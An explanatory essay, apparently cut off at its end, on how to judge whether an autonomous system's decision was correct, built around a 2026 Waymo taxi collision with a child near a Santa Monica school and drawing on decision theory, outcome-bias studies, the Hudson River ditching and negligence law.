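# How to judge whether an autonomous system's decision was correct

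## What makes a real-world decision hard to mark right or wrong

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) also lists uses in space exploration, nuclear decommissioning and household help. These systems act on incomplete information, in environments that nobody can fully describe in advance. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators therefore often have no known correct answer to compare a decision with, even when they know what the machine did and what happened next.

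A "correct" decision can mean the best choice given what the system could have known, a choice as good as a careful human's, or one within the range that experts accept. Some people also want the choice to be based on sound reasons and to stay within what the system had permission to do. Others judge the rule behind the choice by whether it leads to a tolerable number of accidents. The same decision can be correct by one of these standards and wrong by another, as a minor crash in California in January 2026 shows.

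### A crash near a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, operated the taxi. Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page form that started the investigation, describes the crash. It happened within two blocks of the school at normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. The taxi had no safety operator in it.

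The form contains no speeds. Waymo said in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), that the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a fuller account in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from a school camera and the taxi. The empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left, and headed north on 24th Street at 17 mph. The morning was clear and dry. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one on the side away from the taxi, went towards the front of the vehicle, and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The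 taxi hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911.

Two details in that account matter for any verdict. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the site was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, which a car at 17 mph covers in just over a second and a half. The NTSB also describes a queue at a stop sign, whereas NHTSA described double-parked vehicles. Double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off are arguably a stronger sign that children are getting out than a line of waiting traffic is. According to a preliminary police account in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*, the child entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

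### Decision, policy, outcome

A *decision* is the choice of one action among those available, based on the information held at that moment. Driving at 17 mph alongside the queue was a decision, and braking when the child appeared was another. Using the word doesn't imply that the system has a mind. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system perceives to what it does, and each decision is one use of it. Because vehicles in a fleet can share a policy, one crash can raise questions about all of them. NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, all running the same generation of Waymo's *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while switched on. An *outcome* is what followed the decision, in this case a collision, a fall and minor injuries.

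A *specification* states in advance what a system must and must not do. "Keep to the posted limit" is much easier to write than "Slow down where a child might run out", because the second rule requires somebody to say what "might" covers. Makers also specify where the system may drive. Its *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed it for.

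A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written instructions. An engineer can often find the hand-written instruction that set the speed, but a learned component has no such instruction to find. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between the two as a compromise, since written rules are often easier to inspect and verify, while learned methods usually scale better.

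NHTSA faced this inspection problem when it sent Waymo a long list of questions after the crash. It asked for a brief explanation of the system's decision-making, and for extra views of the system's perception and planning wherever video alone left the behaviour unclear. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot learn from it why the taxi was travelling at 17 mph.

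### Questions with answers and questions without

Some decisions have answers that anyone can check. If a chess player says that a move forces checkmate in three, an opponent can check by trying every reply. Most positions have too many possible continuations for that, but the rules still fix which moves are legal and what counts as a win, and both players see the whole board. Similarly, each step in a mathematical proof either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, and a computer can check it.

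Perception, the job of working out what is around the car, comes fairly close to having clear right and wrong answers. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, gives the example of a system that fails to recognise a car ahead. The system has made an error, and any two people will agree on whether the car was there. Engineers can therefore count the errors, and a system that makes fewer is both safer and better.

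Mobileye sees driving policy as hard to mark right or wrong because it depends on a guess about "what would happen next". Suppose a car reaches a junction where it has right of way. One person thinks it safer to yield anyway, and another thinks it safer to go and not block the traffic behind. Neither can point to a fact that settles the question. What happens next also depends partly on what the car does. And people often judge the choice after an accident, when they no longer have to guess.

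This is Mobileye's view, and it favors the company's own product. Mobileye wants regulators to define "reasonable risk" formally, and it offers a scheme for doing so, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which replaces prediction with worst-case assumptions whose limits a regulator can adjust. Mobileye says that a car following the scheme will never cause an accident. Under that promise, the car could still be in a crash like the one in Santa Monica, but it would not be considered to blame.

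The distinction between perception and policy is valid apart from the product, though slightly oversimplified. Mobileye counts a mistake as a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash, and that definition already involves a judgment about which mistakes matter. The distinction is also imperfect in the 24th Street case. Video can establish whether the child was visible at a given instant. Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and if that is right, perception worked. But a sharper camera would not settle whether the car should have allowed for an unseen child behind the Suburban. NHTSA has also asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify groups of children, which falls somewhere between perception and policy. Two people would agree that several children were standing on the pavement, but they could still disagree about how much a car should slow down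 for them.

### Why there is no agreed speed for passing the queue

Real-world decisions are hard to mark right or wrong partly because so many things could matter. On 24th Street, these include the posted limit, the time of day, the children already on the pavement, the crossing guard, the height of the Suburban, the width of the gap behind it and whether a car door has just opened. No specification covers every combination, so traffic law handles the rest with phrases like "drive according to road conditions", which Mobileye reasonably calls vague.

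Even small, closed tasks have this problem. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that must grasp a piece of space debris and draw it in without a collision. The team wrote 20 requirements, including ones for the choice of grasping point and the force of the grip. Tests on a physical rig then showed that the hardware could not meet some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. A system operating on a street outside a school has to deal with far more than a robot arm and one target.

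A complete list of variables would still leave the outcome uncertain. The child came from the taxi's left and the front right of the taxi hit her, so she had almost cleared its path. If she had started running a fraction of a second earlier, the same speed and braking might have produced a near miss that never reached a regulator, while a slightly later start would have left the taxi less room to brake. The decision to drive at 17 mph would have been the same in each case. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether the decision was right, and even a thousand uneventful trips past the same queue would not prove that 17 mph was a sensible speed.

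Then there are the alternatives that nobody tried. Would a slower approach have spared the child? Some rough arithmetic suggests that it could have. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253.

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that began braking at 15.9 mph would stop in the same distance. On these rounded figures, a taxi doing 15 mph, the limit in the adjacent zone, would have stopped just short of the child if it had braked equally hard from the same spot.

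But a slower taxi would probably not have been at the same spot. It would have been further back when the child ran out, and she might have seen it, or she might have run anyway and met the car behind it. Nobody can find out which. Waymo's main defence has the same weakness, because it is also a claim about something that did not happen. The company says that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, a figure that comes from a computer model.

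The last difficulty is that people want conflicting things from a car, which would be true even if everyone could foresee every consequence. Mobileye's example, which resembles the Santa Monica scene, is a residential road where a pedestrian might run out from between vehicles parked on both sides. The safest car would drive slowly enough to stop even for a child on a fast electric bike, but it would block the road, and Mobileye points out that no human drives that way. Society accepts some risk so that people can get around, and speed limits are among the few written rules that specify how much.

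A decision is much easier to check when someone has already settled the trade-off between speed and safety. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotics competition in a simulated warehouse, where robots must work quickly near a human operator. The researchers used existing standards for robots that share space with people to set limits on how close a robot may come, so they could write software to detect breaches. No comparable figure exists for passing a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time. The posted limit of 25 mph is only a maximum, and few people would call that speed careful on that street at that hour.

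The difficulty of marking decisions right or wrong also affects failure statistics. Mobileye proposes that regulators choose an acceptable average time between failures, starting from the human level, which it estimates at about 500,000 miles. This plan is at least workable for perception, but someone has to define a failure of driving policy before anyone can count such failures.

### Two questions about one crash

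Waymo's analysis starts when the child came into view and compares the taxi's response with that of a "fully attentive" human, one of several human benchmarks the company could have chosen. If its figures are right, the difference is large. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. Waymo says this demonstrates the "material safety benefit" of its system.

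NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 to find out whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time and the young pedestrians around it. The agency also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. Much of this concerns the system's general driving policy rather than the one decision to brake. Waymo's comparison cannot answer those policy questions because it starts from "this same situation," which already includes the taxi's approach speed.

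Neither agency has published a conclusion. PE26001 began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 9 November 2026) is mainly about a separate inquiry, but it mentions the January probe and reports no result. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and lists all aspects of the crash as still under investigation.

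The eventual findings may support both sides. The taxi may well have braked better than an attentive person would have, but 17 mph may still have been too fast for that stretch of 24th Street at 8:30 on a school morning.

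## Judging a decision by what could be known at the time

The taxi on 24th Street was already going 17 mph while the child was out of sight behind the Suburban. An investigator can judge that speed *ex post*, by what happened afterwards, or *ex ante*, by what the system could have known when it chose the speed. The speed looks bad ex post because the taxi hit the child, but it could have been either sensible or careless ex ante.

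Decision researchers mostly favour the ex ante view and have a standard method for applying it. The method is easy to apply to invented examples. It is harder to apply to real decisions, where nobody may know the probabilities or the decision-maker may have been able to find out more before acting.

### The drug that is never the best one

The method is to compare *expected utilities*. A utility is a number for how good or bad a result would be. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, then add up the products:

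EU(action) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

The action with the highest total is the best choice on the evidence.

A well-known test case comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's work, including *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Let partial relief be worth 80, a full cure 100 and death −1,000.

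| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected score for B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, and C's is the same. A's is much higher, so the doctor should prescribe A. This is the right decision even though the doctor knows that A is not the best drug for this patient, since either B or C would score 100, but the doctor can't tell which.

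How confident would she have to be before gambling on B? If p is her probability that B is the cure, then B beats A only when

100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 80,

which means p must be above 1,080/1,100, or about 98.2%. A doctor who is 95% sure that B is the cure should still prescribe A.

If a hundred doctors each guess between B and C, about fifty of them will cure their patients completely. Ranking doctors by results would put those fifty above a colleague who prescribed A. But the expected total for all hundred guessers is −45,000, compared with 8,000 for a hundred doctors who prescribe A.

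### Which "ought" is the real one?

Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor who prescribed A did what she ought to have done. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, calls the opposing views "objectivism" and "subjectivism". Roughly, objectivists think that what you ought to do depends on the facts, including facts you have no access to, while subjectivists think it depends on your information. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) sets out a simple, standard version of objectivism on which the morally right action is the one with the best consequences. On this view, the doctor ought to have given whichever of B and C was the cure.

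Objectivists can point to how people give advice. Suppose the doctor phones a pharmacist who knows that C is the cure. "You ought to give C" seems like the true answer to her question. It would be strange for the pharmacist to tell her that she ought to give A because she doesn't yet know which drug is the cure. If the doctor instead learns the truth a week later, she may well say "I should have given C" without admitting carelessness.

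Subjectivists can point to the drug case, in which a conscientious doctor who can't tell B from C gives A. If the objectivist is right, she knowingly does what she ought not to do, though nobody would want a different doctor. An "ought" she can't follow also doesn't help her choose. In the pharmacist case, the phone call supplies new evidence, so the right prescription changes.

The objectivist can still reply that giving A is a sensible way to avoid a terrible wrong when you don't know what is right, but that being sensible isn't the same as being right. One could also accept both senses of "right" and use them for different purposes. Graham disagrees, arguing that moral theories are competing accounts of a single notion of wrongness.

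For judging machines, accepting both senses of "correct" seems good enough. Engineers can use the action that was in fact best to measure how much better information would be worth (20 points in the drug case). The action that was best on the evidence is the fairer test of the choice, because any system has to choose before the result is known. Calling a decision "incorrect" in the objective sense causes confusion when the audience takes it as a finding of carelessness.

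### How results distort the verdict

Telling people to ignore the result doesn't seem to work very well. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) provides the classic evidence, from five studies of how people rate other people's decisions. Participants had the same odds that the decision-maker had, so the result should not have affected their ratings.

In the first study, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged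 0.70 points higher when the result was good. This probably underestimates the effect, because every student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

The second study, with 41 participants, examined one possible explanation for the outcome bias, that a death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death as an argument against surgery. Participants rated the importance of the arguments on each side. Their ratings fit this explanation when a physician chose the surgery, but not when the patient chose it or for decisions about testing. The outcome bias appeared in all of these cases.

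Real doctors may know things that a short description leaves out, so the third study used money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated a man who took the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won.

In the fourth study, Baron and Hershey asked 29 people to predict the physician's future competence as well. A good result raised the prediction by about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, even after the researchers excluded ratings from anyone who thought results were relevant.

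In the fifth study, 111 students each read only one version of a story. In it, a classmate picks from two decks of cards, and a red card wins $20 for both of them. One deck is half red, and the other is a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In some versions the classmate starts with the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a losing card, which suggests the mystery deck has few red cards, than after a winning one. But the students tended to react the opposite way. When the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

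Baron and Hershey also asked eight participants in their first study whether a decision's outcome should affect how it is judged. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight denied having used the outcome at all, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

The finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, with each person seeing one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students, most of these participants said that results should count, and only 44 said that they should not. Among those 44, ratings were still about 0.75 points higher after a success than after a failure. This makes it hard to get an ex ante verdict from the public, because most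 people don't accept the standard and those who do have trouble sticking to it.

Hindsight causes a separate error by changing how likely people think an event was beforehand. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), had people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimate the chances of four possible endings. He told some readers nothing about the ending and told the others that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had. Readers who were told nothing gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, reporting an ending raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

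Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and the gap was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked them to guess how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. The ending people believed also affected which details they thought had mattered. Readers who believed the British had won thought the officers' slowness to learn caution was important, while those who believed the British had lost thought it was rather unimportant.

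The evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed than for outcome bias. The replication database FORRT lists one successful replication of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. If the effect is real, it matters a great deal for rare events like a child running into the road, because Fischhoff found that learning an outcome changed people's estimates of its likelihood most when it had seemed unlikely. Someone who watches the Santa Monica video knows what is behind the Suburban and may feel that any careful driver would have expected it.

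### Could the plane have made it back?

Accident investigators often face this problem. In one of their better-known cases, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York in January 2009 and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Investigators had to judge whether he should have turned back.

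The NTSB's investigation used simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse to test whether the plane could have reached a runway. The pilots knew in advance what they had to do, and they started from a point just before the loss of thrust. Of 15 usable runs, 8 ended in a successful landing after an immediate turn towards an airport. The best option was LaGuardia's runway 13, where 5 out of 7 attempts worked. On the facts alone, the plane could probably have got back.

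But the real crew did not know those facts, and they needed time to notice what had happened, work out how much thrust they had lost and choose a plan. To allow for this, the investigators ran one attempt at runway 13 with a 35-second delay before the turn, and it failed. The NTSB discounted the immediate turns because they left out that time, and concluded that ditching gave "the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". Airbus took a similar view in a filing that MPR News reported in *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010). Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" and the river landing the most appropriate decision.

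One failed run is weak evidence that a delayed return was impossible, but the verdict doesn't depend on that. The direct route back crossed Manhattan, so failure could have killed people on the ground as well as everyone aboard. The captain told investigators that a turn towards LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". Even a fair chance of reaching the runway could therefore be too low to justify the turn, much as a 95% chance of having the right drug is too low to justify giving it.

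Landing in the river was also risky. In 12 usable simulated ditchings, pilots aimed for the shallow descent angle that Airbus had assumed when it certified the plane for landing on water. Only one attempt, flown by an Airbus test pilot, came close. The other 11 were steeper, as the real descent was. The captain chose the better of two risky options, and the survival of everyone aboard doesn't change that assessment.

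The NTSB judged the crew's decisions one at a time, even though the flight ended well. It found the captain's choice of flap setting reasonable and praised him for starting the auxiliary power unit early, a step the crew never reached in their checklist. It also found that he flew the final approach more slowly than he intended, partly because of stress and workload, and that the low speed contributed to a hard touchdown and damage to the fuselage.

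The 35 seconds allows for the time people need to recognise a problem and decide what to do. A computer that recognised the loss of thrust in one second would have had options that the crew lacked, so choosing the river might have been the wrong decision for it. The best choice on the evidence depends on how fast the decision-maker can use that evidence to form a plan.

### When a bad result is fair evidence

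Baron and Hershey say that a result can still be useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If all you know about a launch decision is that the space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. In Hershey and Baron (1992), *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?*, they criticised other research for failing to show that judging by outcomes is a bias.

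Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a car runs one of two driving policies, and an observer thinks they are equally likely. The careless policy crashes 5 times in every 10,000 passes of a school, and the careful one crashes once. The observer picks a single pass at random and sees a crash. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two crash rates:

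1:1 × (5/10,000 ÷ 1/10,000) = 5:1.

The observer should now be about 83% confident that the policy is careless. If the pass is clean, the odds barely move:

1:1 × (9,995/10,000 ÷ 9,999/10,000) ≈ 0.9996:1.

About 4,000 crash-free passes in a row would shift the odds as far towards "careful" as the one crash shifted them towards "careless".

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, which is reasoning backwards from "bad decisions lead to bad results" to "this bad result came from a bad decision". That is a fallacy as a deduction, but the calculation above only shifts the odds, and it leaves a 17% chance that the crash came from the careful policy.

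A stronger reason for caution is that the public hears about cases because they ended in a crash, not through random sampling. Suppose a fleet passes schools a million times and the public hears about every crash. The careful policy will produce about 100 crashes and the careless one about 500. At least one crash is practically certain under either policy, so learning that there was at least one leaves the odds of careless to careful at about 1:1. With 10,000 passes, the chance of at least one crash is about 63% under the careful policy and 99% under the careless one, so learning this raises the odds only to about 1.6:1.

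The Santa Monica crash came to public attention, out of a very large number of trips, because the taxi hit a child. It would have been strong evidence against the taxi's policy if someone had chosen that taxi and street in advance. A reliable count of crashes per pass would still be informative, if anyone had one, and so are the details of the crash. Video of a car speeding past a crowd of children is evidence of carelessness however the viewer came across it.

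A judge who has all the decision-maker's information may still be able to learn from the result. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman imagines a fan who studies everything published about a basketball star's plans and predicts that he will stay with his team, but the star leaves. Bronfman argues that the result bears on whether the prediction was reasonable, although the usual view is that it is irrelevant, since the fan couldn't have known it and good evidence is sometimes misleading. Bronfman's reason is that people are often unsure what their evidence supports. If you knew that an ideal reasoner with your evidence would expect the star to stay, you would be more confident that he would. So when he leaves, you gain at least some evidence that an ideal reasoner would have expected something else.

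This doesn't contradict the experiments by Baron and Hershey, who told participants that 8% of patients die from the operation, so one death could teach them nothing about the risk. No one has a figure like that for the gap in front of the Suburban. An engineer who had estimated the risk at one in ten million would have good reason to check that estimate after hearing about the crash.

### Information the system should have looked for

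The ex ante test can't rely only on the information the decision-maker had, as it has so far, because that would excuse ignorance. A car that couldn't recognise children would never be at fault for driving fast past them.

It is not obvious what information a machine "had" when it made a decision. A car's camera may capture a group of children that its perception software fails to detect. Or the perception software may detect "pedestrians" without passing on to the planning software that they are small and standing outside a school. If assessors count only what reached the planning software, they will conclude that it decided correctly and that perception failed, which is useful for locating the fault. But pedestrians are affected by what the whole car does, so it seems fairer to judge the car on everything that reached its sensors, along with its maps and clock.

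When a system could have got information that it didn't have, it helps to treat getting that information as one more possible action, with its own benefits and drawbacks. Suppose Jackson's doctor has a perfect test that shows which of B and C is the cure. Prescribing the cure is worth 100, so if testing reduces the value by 5, testing first and then prescribing is worth 95. Prescribing A straight away is worth only 80, so it is now a mistake, even though A is still the best drug to prescribe without the test result.

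However, a decision-maker has no duty to run a test that can't change the decision, because its result isn't worth even a small expense or delay. Suppose the test is free but only 95% accurate. The doctor needs to be 98.2% sure before giving up A, so she will prescribe A whatever the test shows.

People seem to find this hard to accept. One of Baron and Hershey's cases involved a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, whose physician would treat her only if the chance reached 20%. An available X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give false alarms in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive X-ray her chance of cancer would be

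(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%,

which is still too low for treatment. The X-ray had costs and risks and couldn't affect what happened next. Participants in the second study nevertheless gave the physician who ordered it positive ratings on average, and the physician who skipped it negative ones, whether or not the woman turned out to have cancer. A public inquiry could easily make the same mistake and fault a system for failing to collect data that would have made no difference.

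Baron and Hershey point out that more information might have helped whether a decision turns out well or badly, but people are more likely to think of this after a bad result. A fair reviewer asks whether looking for more information was worth what would be lost by doing so, given what was known at the time. In the Hudson River landing, time spent looking for more information used up height that the plane could not regain.

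This approach requires someone to estimate what a test or sensor would have been worth, and that estimate also rests on limited information. A car can't add a better sensor during a trip, so if getting the missing information required different hardware or training, the decision to examine is one that engineers made months or years earlier.

### Seventeen miles an hour, before the child appeared

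On 24th Street, the car could have gathered more information by slowing down. Suppose the queue was 100 feet long. A car passes it in about 4.0 seconds at 17 mph and about 5.7 seconds at 12 mph. At the lower speed, the sensors have about 40% longer to detect a foot under a bumper or a head above a bonnet, and the car needs less room to stop if they do.

Slowing down adds 1.7 seconds of delay. Suppose, for illustration, that people would accept 100 hours (360,000 seconds) of delay, spread over many trips, to prevent one collision like this one. Slowing down is then the better choice if it has more than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing such a collision. A system could therefore be wrong to pass at 17 mph even if it is right to think that a child almost certainly won't run out. The threshold is higher if cars are waiting behind, because the delay counts for more, and much lower if a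 collision might kill.

Waymo may be able to estimate from its cars' recordings whether the real chance was above the threshold. The company would struggle to argue that its system lacked the relevant facts about the place, since the taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The child was hidden, but the system could have known about the school, the hour and the queue before she appeared, and the strongest criticism of the speed relies only on such facts.

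Investigators could reduce the effect of hindsight by asking people who don't know the outcome, as Fischhoff did with some of his groups. They could stop the video just before the child comes into view, mix the clip with others from uneventful school runs, and ask experienced drivers who haven't heard about the crash how fast they would go. The other clips are needed because a driver who receives a single video from a safety agency will guess that something is about to happen.

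## Which human a machine should be compared with

One way to judge the taxi's speed is to ask experienced drivers how fast they would pass the queue on 24th Street. But people who argue about automated driving compare machines with several different humans, often without saying which. The same 17 mph is acceptable by some of these comparisons and careless by others.

### Five yardsticks on 24th Street

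The least demanding yardstick is the *average driver*, which covers everybody now on the road, including people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Those people make the average much worse than ordinary sober driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful people do 90% of the driving and crash once per million miles, while impaired and distracted people do the other 10% and crash 11 times per million miles. The average is then

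0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles.

A machine with 1.8 crashes per million miles crashes 10% less often than this average but nearly twice as often as the careful majority.

An average is awkward to apply to a single crash. On 24th Street, some drivers would have crept past the school and others would have been looking at a phone. The best anyone can do is imagine all of them in the taxi's place and compare the typical harm with the harm the taxi caused. A car that brakes hard as soon as a child appears very probably causes less harm than is typical of those drivers.

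The *attentive driver* is sober, awake and watching the road. Waymo calls its version NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on"), according to *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a Changing Lanes newsletter article about the crash. Waymo based its 14 mph estimate on this driver, and if that figure is right, the taxi easily meets this standard.

The *careful and competent driver* is attentive, and also prudent enough to slow down before a hazard appears. Changing Lanes attributes this standard to Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for decades. He argues that a careful driver approaching a chaotic school drop-off slows down before any child runs out. The taxi probably fails this test if careful drivers go past such a queue at 10 or 12 mph, and passes if they go past at 17 mph.

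Careful drivers also keep to speed limits. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) says the taxi was probably over the limit in the 15-mph zone that ended 40 feet before the crash site. This is plausible but not certain, because the taxi could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and then sped up. If it braked for the last 15 feet, it had about 25 feet in which to gain 2 mph, which takes only gentle acceleration. It had also recently turned a corner, so it may still have been speeding up.

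A *professional driver* carries passengers for a living. Changing Lanes equates this standard with Koopman's, but separating them is useful because the law requires every licensed driver to be careful, while people expect more from a bus driver. A professional who works the school run knows that children get out of cars in the queue as well as at the kerb. Waymo runs a commercial taxi service, and this taxi had just delivered a passenger to the school, so comparing it with a professional seems fair, and that comparison makes 17 mph harder to defend.

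The most demanding standard is the *best decision physically possible*. For a given approach speed, this means full braking as soon as the child became visible. If the approach is also judged, the best decision for the child was for the vehicle to wait or take another street. This standard is useful for measuring how much a system could still improve, but it is unreasonable as a pass mark.

| Yardstick | What this driver does on 24th Street | Likely verdict on the taxi |
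|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Anything from creeping past to texting | Pass |
| Attentive driver | Arrives at 17 mph and reacts at human speed | Pass, if Waymo's model is right |
| Careful and competent driver | Slows for the queue before seeing a child | Doubtful, probably a fail |
| Professional driver | Also expects children to get out mid-queue | Fail, unless professionals also do 17 mph |
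| Best physically possible | Waits or goes another way | Fail |

The verdict changes if the imagined driver is careful as well as attentive, because the test then includes the vehicle's speed before the child appeared.

### The reasonable person and the responsible doctor

Courts have long judged negligence by asking what an imagined *reasonable person* would have done in the defendant's position. A defendant can't escape liability by showing that most people are just as careless, because the reasonable person is not an average. Doing one's best isn't a defence either. In Nettleship v Weston (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified one, although a learner could hardly be expected to meet it. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car gets no allowance for being a new kind of driver.

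The phrase "careful and competent" comes from British traffic law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) describes this standard as the legal benchmark for human drivers. The Act also takes into account anything the driver is shown to have known. Prosecutors can rarely prove what a person noticed, but an automated car's recordings may show exactly what it detected.

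Most jurors can picture careful driving but not careful electroconvulsive therapy, which the jury had to assess in Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). A patient suffered fractures during the treatment after doctors gave him no muscle relaxant and did not hold him down. Medical opinion was split on both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

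Bolam left open the possibility that a whole group of respectable doctors could have a bad reason for what they do. The House of Lords dealt with this in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital with breathing trouble suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, though they expected this to be rare. The family still lost because the judge had found the expert opinion supporting the doctor defensible.

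Together, Bolam and Bolitho allow a range of acceptable decisions but require a check on the reasons behind them. Suppose some driving instructors would pass the queue at 17 mph and others at 10. Under Bolam, the taxi's speed would be defensible if the first group were a responsible body. Under Bolitho, that group would also need to have weighed the chance of a hidden child against the seconds saved. This check would matter even more if the "responsible body" were the companies that build automated cars, because there are only a few of them and without the check they could make a practice acceptable by all adopting it.

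### Would a reasonable machine be a better standard?

It is debatable whether a machine should be compared with a human at all. The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed that once computers are safer than people at a task and practical to use, courts should judge them by what a "reasonable computer" would have done. He would eventually apply this standard to human defendants too. Under this standard, a court would compare the taxi on 24th Street with other good automated taxis.

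A human standard can be too lenient on machines. An automated car can watch in every direction and never gets tired, so if it reacts no faster than an attentive person, it isn't making full use of those advantages. A human standard could also be too strict, by requiring machines to understand a wave or a glance as well as people do.

If a machine is compared with other machines, there may be too few of them to show what is reasonable. The first company to reach a city would be compared mainly with itself. If every system shared a blind spot for children behind parked cars, each would seem reasonable compared with the others. The standard would also change with every software release, so a car could become unreasonable without any change in how it drives. Jurors can use their own experience to judge a human driver, but they would have to rely on experts to tell them what a good machine does.

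An assessor could avoid most of these problems with a mixed standard, by asking how a careful human would have driven with the machine's sensors and reaction time. The care owed to the child then doesn't depend on how cautious the rest of the industry is, and the car doesn't pass just because it saw as well as a human would have.

### How Britain chose its driver

Before publishing their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards for comparing these vehicles with human drivers. Option A was a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, option B was a car as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, and option C was a car safer overall than the average driver.

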